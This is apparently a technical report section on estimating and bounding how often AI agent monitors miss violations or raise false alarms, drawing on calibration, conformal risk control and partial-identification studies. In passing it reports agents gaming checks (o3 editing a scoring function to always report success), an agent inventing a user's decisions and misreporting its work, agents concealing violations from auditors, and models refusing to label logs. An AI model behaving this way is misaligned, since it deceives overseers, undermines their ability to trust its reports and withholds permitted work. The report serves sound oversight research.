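| None | – | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 73 | 35% to 100% |
| 500 | 1 | 20 | 1 to 110 | 27% to 98% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 20 | 13 to 31 | 56% to 75% |

Even if reviewers had found no violations in the 500 sessions, the monitor could still have missed more than half of all violations. Checking 5,000 sessions gives a useful estimate but takes ten times the work. Reviewers can reduce the work by checking more of the sessions that the monitor scored as somewhat suspicious and fewer of those it scored as harmless, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This works well if most misses fall just below the threshold, but badly if the monitor lacked the deciding fact, because those misses may have received the lowest scores.

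These intervals also assume that the reviewers make no mistakes. When violations are rare, even a small rate of wrong labels can greatly distort the estimate. If reviewers wrongly labelled 3% of acceptable sessions as violations, they would report about 15 extra violations in the sample of 500. The developer would then estimate about 317 misses instead of 20, and a detection rate of 11% instead of 67%. A second, better-informed review of every apparent violation in the sample removes most of this error, and it takes little work because there are so few to check.

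The opposite mistake is harder to correct, because if a harmful deletion looks fine in the transcript, reviewers will label it acceptable and nobody will look again. A random sample can reveal only the misses that reviewers can recognize. Gans and Holden (2026) point out in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that audits can also change the evidence they rely on. In their economic model, stronger auditing leads agents to better conceal the violations they still commit. The number of violations that auditors find could therefore fall faster than the number that occur.

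Planting known violations is another way to look for misses. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) does this to test a detector that flags agents for reaching an answer without doing the work. Most of the runs the detector flagged contained a value that matched the reference answer but did not appear in anything the agent had read or computed. To check for false alarms, reviewers compared all 63 flagged runs from two models, Sonnet and GPT-Sol, with the records and confirmed every verdict.

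To check for misses, the experimenters took runs that the detector had cleared and inserted the reference answer. When nothing in the run accounted for the value, the detector flagged 36 of 38. When code in the run had produced the value, making it legitimate, the detector flagged only 2 of 45. Because the experimenters planted the values, they knew the correct labels without interpreting anything. The test shows that the detector rarely misses this kind of cheating, but not how many runs with other kinds of cheating it had cleared.

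### How much 52 cases can show

Real violations are hard to collect, so test sets are often small. Anthropic reported that auto mode's monitor missed 17% of overeager actions, but that figure comes from 52 cases, about 9 of which were missed. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

Small test sets also make it hard to tell whether a change to a monitor has helped. Suppose a new version reduces the true miss rate from 17% to 10%. A developer who tests the old and new versions on separate sets of cases needs about 370 violations in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Running both versions on the same cases usually requires fewer, because differences between the cases then affect the comparison less.

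A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the violations the developer cares about. Anthropic's 52 are not, because someone had to notice each one first. Overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing from the sample, and they may also be harder for a monitor to catch. If so, the true miss rate could lie outside the interval.

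Error rates on synthetic cases can be measured fairly precisely, but nobody knows how closely they match error rates on real ones. Anthropic's monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it shouldn't go, with an interval of about 4% to 7%.

### Four sources of test cases

Developers can write example violations, collect incidents that staff report, label existing transcripts by hand, or have a model search real sessions. Each method leaves out something different.

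| Source | How the label is decided | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic violations | The developer wrote the violation | Real violations may look different |
| Incidents reported by staff | Someone noticed and investigated | Leaves out whatever nobody noticed |
| Transcripts labelled by hand | Reviewers read each one | The deciding fact may not be in the transcript |
| Real sessions searched by a model | A judge applies written criteria | The judge's own misses go uncounted |

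The best-known set of hand-labelled transcripts is MALT, which METR released in October 2025. It contains 10,919 runs by 21 models on software and research tasks. METR was mainly interested in reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score by cheating, and sandbagging, where an agent deliberately underperforms. METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of the runs and labelled 1,676 as showing behavior of interest and 1,014 as benign.

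Natural examples were scarce. METR found 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking by looking for anomalous scores, searching for keywords and using models to classify transcripts. It found no natural cases of severe sandbagging. For most of the remaining examples, it instructed agents to misbehave, then had a model remove mentions of those instructions from their reasoning. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and may not be realistic, and that some sandbagging probably can't be detected from a transcript.

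The other 8,229 runs are presumed benign because METR's searches found nothing in them. Based on the runs it did review, METR estimates that about 490 of the 8,229 (6%) are mislabeled. If a developer treated them all as benign, a monitor that made no mistakes would appear to have a false positive rate of 6%. METR avoided this problem by testing monitors only on the reviewed runs. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 80–90% of the misbehavior.

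Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests in October 2026 with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had edited a scoring function to always report success. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs.

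Hall and Thompson also found that they had to sift through more false alarms when they tried harder to catch every real problem. A 5% false positive rate looks much better in MALT than it would in ordinary use, because 62% of the reviewed runs in MALT show some behavior of interest. If an auditor with that false positive rate catches 90% of those runs, about 97% of its flags are correct. If only 2% of sessions contain violations, the same auditor raises 490 false alarms per 10,000 sessions while catching 180 violations, so only 27% of its flags are correct.

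Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not suitable for catching nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. An estimate can indeed correct for an auditor's errors:

share of violations = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

If an auditor with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 6.7% of sessions, the formula gives a violation rate of 2%. But when violations are rare, most flags are false alarms, so this estimate is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If the true false positive rate is 4%, the estimate rises to 3.1%, and if it is 6%, the estimate falls to 0.8%. Even a threshold set on all 1,014 of METR's reviewed benign runs leaves the false positive rate uncertain by about one percentage point either way. The auditors are therefore better suited to measuring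 common misbehavior than rare violations, unless people also check a sample of the flags.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) measured misbehavior in 8,600 real coding sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and from Transluce, the AI research organization where Zhang works. A Claude Opus 5 judge checked the sessions for overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and for weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission.

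| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Weakening monitoring or review | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The large difference between the two sets of sessions matters when testing a monitor because precision depends on the base rate. To predict precision, a developer needs cases from the setting where the monitor will run.

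The SWE-chat rates are more statistically precise than any rate based on 52 cases. The interval for weakening review is about 1.6% to 2.3%, but it doesn't account for the judge's errors, and the Transluce team mostly checked for false alarms. They refined the criteria by spot-checking cases the judge had called severe, then had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe verdict. Neither step could reveal severe cases the judge had missed. The team also compared the judge with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts, which could reveal some misses, but the true rates may still be higher than the reported ones.

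The judge's instructions, given in full in a longer version of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, also affect how it handles missing context. If the transcript neither confirms nor contradicts a claim, and nobody would have expected the agent to verify it, the judge should be cautious about counting the claim as overselling. This is a sensible way to avoid false accusations, but the judge may miss a false claim if the evidence against it lies outside the transcript.

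One example in the instructions shows how useful later messages can be. An agent was supposed to ask a user about product decisions, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented the user's choices and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. The user then wrote that they were confused because they had never been asked anything, and the agent admitted making up the decisions. A careful monitor might have noticed the empty answers at the time, but a later reviewer could also read the user's complaint, which left little doubt that the agent had invented the choices.

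### What outsiders can learn from published figures

People outside an AI company have even less context than its reviewers, because they depend on what the company publishes. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, examines what OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed about monitors that review the agents used by their own staff after the agents have acted. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything on the subject. The paper concludes that outsiders can't judge from these disclosures how well either company's monitoring works overall.

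Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. But later filters can discard a flagged transcript before any person reads it, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the attacks reach human review.

GovAI also gives little weight to OpenAI's monitor having flagged every case employees had reported. Employees may notice only obvious misbehavior, which a monitor would probably catch too. The number of cases also matters, because if employees had reported 20 and the monitor had flagged them all, its miss rate on cases of that kind could still be as high as 17%.

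GovAI recommends that companies report four figures:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring system sends to human review
- the share of those attacks that the human reviewers then escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

Multiplying the first three figures gives the share of attacks that lead to a response. If a company monitors 99% of outputs, its system sends 90% of the attacks in those outputs to human review, and reviewers escalate 80% of those, then about 71% of attacks lead to a response. This assumes that attacks are no more common in unmonitored outputs than in monitored ones. A company that published only the 90% would make its monitoring look considerably better than it is. The fourth figure measures whether the response comes early enough to limit the harm.

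GovAI's fifth recommendation is to make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks companies fear, because otherwise the second and third figures are not very informative. This recommendation is the hardest to follow, since companies have few real attacks to use for comparison. They could at least publish examples of their synthetic attacks so outsiders could judge how obvious they are. For the risks in this report, the examples should include actions that look acceptable until someone checks a fact outside the transcript.

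Outside reviewers don't always get more access than the public. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report using only Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only a company's report can check whether its reasoning follows from its evidence, but to check the miss rate they would need to draw their own sample of unflagged sessions and have the facts needed to label them.

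## Bounding errors when the context stays missing

Sometimes nobody can get the deciding fact before the monitor has to respond. A branch's owner may be away, or the record that would settle the case may be confidential. A developer can still use labelled past cases to limit how often the monitor errs, calculate how high its error rate could be, or make each wrong verdict less harmful.

### When abstaining is worth its cost

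A monitor that abstains passes the case to a reviewer, which takes time but may prevent an error. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a study of monitors that check tool calls before they run, traces the theory of abstaining to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970.

Chow's rule adds a third option to the cost threshold described earlier. If abstaining has a fixed cost, c_abstain, the monitor should abstain when the probability of a violation, q, satisfies:

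c_abstain / c_miss < q < 1 − c_abstain / c_block

Suppose a wrongful block carries a loss of 1, a missed violation 50 and a review 0.3. The monitor should then abstain and request a review whenever the probability of a violation is between 0.6% and 70%. In the worked example, a bulk deletion has a 5.8% chance of being unauthorized if the monitor can't see approval tickets. The expected loss is 2.9 for allowing it, 0.94 for blocking it and 0.3 for abstaining.

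This assumes that the reviewer always reaches the right verdict. In Yan's experiment, people approved 46% of the overreaching actions that a model referred to them. With a reviewer like that, the loss from abstaining on the bulk deletion would be about 1.6, so the monitor should block the deletion instead. Abstaining makes sense only if the reviewer has the missing fact or can get it.

Chow's rule also requires a reliable probability, and most monitors produce only a score. Selective classification can work with a score alone. The monitor gives a verdict only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and the developer measures coverage (the share of cases that get a verdict) and selective risk (the share of those verdicts that are wrong) at different thresholds. If a monitor gives verdicts on 700 of 1,000 actions and gets 7 wrong, its coverage is 70% and its selective risk is 1%.

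A useless monitor can have a low selective risk, just as it can have high overall accuracy. If those 700 actions included 7 violations, a monitor that allowed all 700 would also have a selective risk of 1%.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies selective classification to language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. A cheap model, Mistral-7B, judges first. If it isn't confident enough, the case goes to GPT-3.5 and then, if needed, to GPT-4. If none of them is confident enough, the system abstains.

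Jung and colleagues set the thresholds using 500 human-labelled cases. For each threshold, they calculated the highest disagreement rate that was still plausible given the sample, and accepted the threshold only if that rate met the target. They found that the models' own confidence was too high, so they prompted each model several times with different examples of human preferences and measured how well the answers agreed.

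They repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data, aiming to meet the target in at least 90% of them.

| Method | Summaries: cases decided | Summaries: runs with 90% agreement | Chat answers: cases decided | Chat answers: runs with 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 always answers | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
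| GPT-4, threshold without a margin for sampling error | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three models, threshold with a margin | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The margin for sampling error accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, a threshold that met the target on the calibration set missed it on new cases about half the time. But the full system abstained on 44% of summaries and 37% of chat answers, so someone else would have to judge those.

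The system mostly abstained on cases where people disagreed with each other, so its confidence reflected ambiguity in the text. A missing fact may not make the text ambiguous. When an agent deletes a colleague's branch, for example, the transcript can look ordinary, and every simulated reviewer might confidently allow the deletion. Calibration labels from people who had checked who owned the branch would reveal these confident errors. The developer might then find that no threshold meets the target, in which case the monitor would have to abstain on everything.

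### A bound on the miss rate

Conformal risk control sets a threshold that limits a chosen kind of error on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proved in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) that it works for any bounded loss that can't increase as the system becomes more cautious. Missed violations qualify, because flagging additional actions can't make a monitor miss more violations. In the following steps, flagging an action means blocking it or passing it to a reviewer.

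1. The developer collects n labelled violations that played no part in building the monitor.
2. The monitor gives each one a suspicion score.
3. For each possible threshold, the developer calculates R, the share of these violations that the monitor would let through.
4. The developer chooses the highest threshold for which R is low enough to meet the target miss rate, α:

(nR + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 accounts for the next violation. Adding that violation to the calibration set would give n + 1 cases. If it is equally likely to be any of them, the chance that the monitor misses it equals the share of them that the monitor misses. The developer doesn't know whether the monitor would miss the new case, so the formula counts it as a miss. The resulting threshold is at least as strict as the one the developer would choose after seeing the new case.

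With 52 violations and a target of 5%, the monitor may miss at most one, because one miss gives a bound of 2/53, or 3.8%, and two give 3/53, or 5.7%. A target of 1% needs at least 99 violations, even if the monitor misses none. With fewer, the monitor can meet the target only by flagging everything.

Anthropic's monitor missed about 9 of its 52 overeager actions, so that setting would qualify only for a target miss rate of 19% or more. The stricter first stage alone would qualify for a target of about 8%, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls. Neither target would be guaranteed, because Anthropic tuned the first stage on these same overeager actions, which therefore aren't independent of the monitor.

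The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With 52 cases and a threshold that misses one of them, there is about a 26% chance that the true miss rate is above 5%, and about a 3% chance that it is above 10%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses a stronger guarantee for false alarms, which holds with a chosen level of confidence for the developer's particular calibration set. The same mathematics applies to misses. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, a developer needs at least 59 independent violations with no misses. For 1%, the minimum is 299. With 52 violations and no misses, the lowest miss rate the developer could guarantee at the same confidence is 5.6%.

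The bound from conformal risk control holds even if the monitor has very little context, because flagging almost everything always satisfies it. Ray makes the same point about monitors that block actions. Missing context therefore causes more false alarms. In the worked example, a monitor with access to tickets can catch 95% of violations by flagging every action without a ticket, which flags 5% of authorized actions. To catch 95% with access only to the command, a monitor must flag every bulk deletion and a random half of everything else, which flags 65% of authorized actions.

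Selective risk, the share of errors among the verdicts a monitor gives, doesn't always fall as the monitor becomes more cautious, because the monitor may abstain on verdicts that would have been correct. The original conformal risk control method can fail badly on losses like this. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends it to cover them.

### What the guarantees cover in agents

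*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone. One model scores the risk of each proposed tap or keystroke, and the phone carries out the action if the score is below a calibrated threshold. Otherwise, a second model decides whether to ask the user, abandon the task or have the agent reconsider.

Their method limits the share of proposed steps that are both harmful and carried out. This is much weaker than a limit on the miss rate. If 2% of proposed steps are harmful, a monitor that allows everything satisfies a limit of 5%. The limit also doesn't apply to the share of executed steps that are harmful. If the system carries out only half of the proposed steps, a limit of 1% of proposed steps allows up to 2% of the executed ones to be harmful.

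On MobileRisk, a public benchmark of phone agents, CORA caught 76% of the unsafe cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones. On Feng and colleagues' own tasks, its rate of unnecessary intervention was only 0.4% for the 150 ordinary tasks but 19% for the 150 harmful ones.

A guarantee across all actions can also hide failures in a small group of them. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, studied whether untrusted text had altered individual fields in an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient of a payment. Fields that determine where an action goes made up about 12% of all fields. A 1% limit on violations across all fields could therefore allow violations in about 8% of these fields, if every violation occurred there.

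Rahman and colleagues solved this by calibrating each type of field separately, but that requires enough cases of each type. No calibration set contained more than 22 credential fields. The lowest limit they could have guaranteed for credentials averaged 6.7% for GPT-4o and 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, so they pooled credentials with other high-risk fields. The pooled guarantee of 1% doesn't apply to credentials on their own.

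A developer who wants a separate guarantee for each kind of missing context would face the same problem. If only 5 of 52 violations involved a colleague's property, the lowest limit the developer could guarantee for that group would be 1/6, or about 17%.

Errors also accumulate over a session. Gao calculates that a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate per step has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in 10 steps, and 64% in 20, if the errors are independent. A guarantee for each action can therefore still leave a high chance of error over a long session. A guarantee for whole sessions requires calibrating on whole sessions, which usually leaves far fewer independent cases. One of Gao's tests had only 23 sessions for calibration. Even a 10% limit on false alarms at 95% confidence requires at least 29, so no threshold qualified.

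### When new cases differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones, which may no longer be true if a monitor moves to a new workplace. Rahman and colleagues give a standard bound, under which the average loss can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new cases. A limit of 5% becomes 15% if that distance is 0.1. Developers rarely know the distance, so they usually can't use the bound.

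In practice, how well these methods meet their error targets varies widely. Jung and colleagues' system still met its target in more than 90% of runs when it was calibrated on answers from one set of models and tested on answers from others. Gao's monitors did worse, with thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% producing rates of 18.7–20.0% on new test cases. In *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), conformal risk control with a target of 5% reached an error rate of 14.6% on a rearranged stream of school mathematics problems.

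The guarantee can fail completely even when a model is still usually right. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) tested models that classify network traffic, using a method that produces a set of possible labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. On traffic from a different dataset, two models still chose the right label 77–78% of the time, but their sets never contained it. The models had become less confident, so even their correct answers no longer passed the threshold for inclusion in the set. The method has no built-in warning for this. A developer could detect so large a change by tracking the size of the sets, but would need labelled cases from the new setting to restore the guarantee.

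*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's earlier decisions change the situations it meets later, so its later steps may not resemble the ones used for calibration. Blocking an action can also change what the agent tries next. Ray shows that when this happens, recordings of the agent working without the monitor may not reveal how often the monitor will err. A developer therefore has to test the monitor and agent together.

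*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for limiting how far a new version of an agent can depart from one known to be safe. Suppose the new version is never more than three times as likely as the old one to take any given action in the same situation. If 1% of the old version's actions caused harm, at most 3% of the new version's will. The method uses data from the old version to choose the largest safe departure, and it requires the probability of each action under both versions. The guarantee covers changes in the agent but not in its surroundings, so it could fail in a new workplace.

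Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid assumptions about future cases by adjusting the system's caution after each outcome:

new caution = old caution + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 after a harmful outcome and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With a target of 5%, one harmful outcome raises caution as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. The long-run average loss converges to the target or below, even if the cases change in the worst possible way. But the guarantee covers only the average, so it permits a run of serious failures that later successes balance out.

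The method also requires the developer to observe each outcome, which is often impossible when context is missing. If nobody notices that a deleted branch belonged to a colleague, the system counts the deletion as harmless and becomes less cautious. If the developer observes only half of the harmful outcomes, a system that keeps the observed rate of harm at 5% has a true rate of about 10%.

### Bounds that assume nothing about the missing facts

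A developer who doesn't trust any assumption about the unresolved cases can calculate the lowest and highest possible error rates. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification, for data with missing answers.

Suppose reviewers label 9,000 of 10,000 actions, finding 20 violations, and can't resolve the other 1,000. If none of the unresolved actions are violations, the overall rate is 0.2%. If all of them are, it is 10.2%. The true rate is between these two figures as long as the 9,000 labels are correct, which depends on what the reviewers could see.

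The same reasoning gives ranges for the monitor's errors. Suppose the monitor blocked 16 of the 20 known violations, 30 of the 8,980 actions known to be acceptable, and 50 of the 1,000 unresolved actions.

| Rate | Resolved cases only | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that are violations | 0.22% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| False positive rate | 0.33% | 0.30% | 0.89% |
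| Precision | 35% | 17% | 69% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 5.7% | 98% |

The false positive rate is known almost exactly, but the miss rate could be nearly anything. Because violations are rare, any among the 950 unresolved actions that the monitor allowed could greatly outnumber the known ones. Suppose reviewers resolve another 900 cases, including 45 of the 50 that the monitor blocked, and find that all 900 are acceptable. The miss rate could still be anywhere from 16% to 86%.

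Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't narrow these ranges. If reviewers can't resolve 10% of cases, the range for the violation rate stays 10 percentage points wide, even with a million actions. *Equilibrium decisions under partial observation* (Ghoroghi, Rezgui and Ghaemi, 2026) proves a related result for a simple statistical model. If omitted variables could shift a measurement by some amount, an effect up to twice that size can't be reliably detected, however many observations are collected.

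A developer can narrow the range by adding an assumption and stating it openly. If unresolved actions are at most ten times as likely to be violations as resolved ones, the overall violation rate is at most 0.42%. A better option is to investigate a random sample of the unresolved cases thoroughly. If investigators resolve 100 of the 1,000 and find 5 violations, the 95% interval for the overall rate is about 0.4% to 1.3%. This works only if they can resolve every case in the sample.

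In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) apply partial identification to privacy. They consider an agent that can read private records and sends messages to another agent. An auditor knows exactly how often each message occurs but can't see which private record lies behind it. They prove that even when the agent's message frequencies match those of a trusted agent, a range of leakage usually remains possible.

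In one example, a private fact is equally likely to be true or false, and the agent sends one of two messages, with probabilities of two thirds and one third. A single message could reveal anywhere from 0 to 0.459 bits about the fact, out of a possible 1 bit. More auditing of the same kind can't narrow this range, because the auditor already knows the frequencies exactly. To find the true value, the auditor would need a trustworthy record that links messages to private facts.

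Pandey and colleagues propose restricting what the agent can send. In their test, an agent reads an incident report and directs it to one of 16 destinations. Software reduces the agent's message to a standard form containing only the destination. Each message can then reveal at most 0.028 bits about a private yes-or-no fact in the report, and the receiving agent makes the same decisions as before.

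The limit is so low because the correct destination depends only on the task and the agent chose it 98.6% of the time, which leaves little room for private information. A short list of permitted messages isn't enough on its own, since a choice among 16 could convey up to 4 bits. The drawback is that the agent can't send anything useful outside the standard form. The test used a small model and invented reports, so other tasks may not fit a fixed format as easily.

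### Making a wrong verdict less costly

Without any assumptions, the range for a single unresolved action is 0% to 100%, which resembles the inconclusive verdict in run-time verification. The monitor still has to respond, but a developer can reduce the harm of a miss, a wrongful block or both.

Reducing either cost also moves the blocking threshold. The following table shows the effect on the command-only monitor from the worked example.

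| Situation | Cost of a miss | Cost of a wrongful block | Block above | Best rule | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions are permanent and a block stops the work | 50 | 1 | 2.0% | Block bulk deletions | 3,940 |
| Someone can undo a deletion | 5 | 1 | 16.7% | Allow everything | 1,000 |
| A block costs only a retry | 50 | 0.1 | 0.2% | Block everything | 980 |
| Both | 5 | 0.1 | 2.0% | Block bulk deletions | 394 |

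Either change alone reduces the loss about as much as giving the monitor access to the tickets, which brought it down to 990. With both changes, the threshold returns to 2.0% and the monitor gives the same verdicts as before, but each error causes a tenth as much loss.

The third row is unrealistic because a retry keeps the loss small only if the agent can find an alternative that the monitor allows, and there is none if the monitor blocks everything. OpenAI's coding agent recovered on its own after more than half of denials. If half of wrongful blocks each add a loss of 0.1 and the rest add 1, the average is 0.55 and the threshold is 1.1%. The monitor should then block only bulk deletions, for a total loss of 2,617.

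**Reversible actions.** A project could keep deleted branches for 30 days before erasing them, which helps only if someone notices a mistake in that time. Suppose having to restore a branch counts as a loss of 2 and losing it permanently counts as a loss of 50. If people notice 90% of wrongful deletions within 30 days, the average loss from a miss is 6.8, the threshold is 12.8%, and the monitor should allow a bulk deletion with a 5.8% chance of being unauthorized. If they notice only half, the average loss is 26, the threshold is 3.7%, and the monitor should block the same deletion. Some harms, such as a leak of private data, can't be undone.

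Delaying an action gives people a chance to supply the missing fact. Suppose a project holds each bulk deletion of branches for a day and notifies the branches' owners, who stop 80% of the unauthorized deletions and none of the authorized ones. If each miss counts as a loss of 50 and each wrongful block as a loss of 1, the remaining misses total 2,800, compared with 3,940 if the monitor blocks every bulk deletion. The delay is worthwhile if waiting adds a loss of less than about 0.37 per deletion. It would be a poor choice for urgent work, such as repairing a failed service.

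**Narrow permissions.** If an agent's credentials allow it to delete only merged branches, a wrong verdict can't let it delete unmerged work. Limits on quantity help in the same way. In one of Ray's examples, a payments assistant may not send any recipient more than a fixed total per day. Software can enforce this limit exactly because it depends only on the payments. By contrast, a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients requires a fallible judgment about what counts as personal. A limit for each recipient doesn't cap the total loss if the agent can pay many recipients, so a developer would also need an overall limit.

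When Anthropic's monitor blocks an action because the user hasn't clearly authorized it, it returns the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach, so the agent can usually recover from a wrongful block with one retry. This matters even at a false positive rate of 0.4%, because a session with 200 tool calls has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block if errors are independent. If each wrongful block ended the session, more than half of sessions that long would end early.

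Retries don't fully solve the problem, because Claude Code stops the agent after 20 blocks in a session. In unattended mode it ends the process, since there is nobody to ask. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, wrongful blocks alone would reach that limit after about 5,000 tool calls on average. A developer who runs agents unattended for long periods may need a limit based on the rate of blocks instead of the total.

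Refusal can also prevent a large share of legitimate work. Rahman and colleagues compared several defenses on recorded runs of agents under attack:

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed if the system rejects flagged calls | Tasks completed if it restores trusted values | Harmless fields changed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Block whole calls | 1.0% | 22.0% | 27.2% | 44.8% |
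| Separate calibrated limit for each type of field | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

With the calibrated limits, rejecting every flagged call reduced the share of tasks completed from 35.1% to 9.9%. Replacing only the suspicious value with a trusted one, such as the account number the user gave, recovered most of that loss. The recorded agents couldn't respond to a block, so the comparison may overstate the loss for agents that can try something else. In one small test, a phone agent completed more ordinary tasks with CORA (8 of 20) than without it (6 of 20), which Feng and colleagues attribute to the system prompting the agent to correct its own mistakes.

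Refusing can also be unsafe. If an agent has moved half the records from one database to another, blocking the next step may leave both unusable. Overman and Bayati's guarantee requires a default action that is safe in every situation, so for tasks like this a developer has to design one, such as restoring the original database.

| Approach | Assumption | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated abstention | New violations resemble the labelled ones | The average miss rate is at most α | Labelled violations (at least 99 for a 1% target), plus reviews or false alarms |
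| Partial identification | The labels on resolved cases are correct | The true rate lies within a stated range | The range may be too wide to guide a decision |
| Limits on damage | Software enforces the limit, or someone notices and reverses the action in time | Each wrong verdict does less harm, but errors may be just as frequent | Delays, retries and lost legitimate work |
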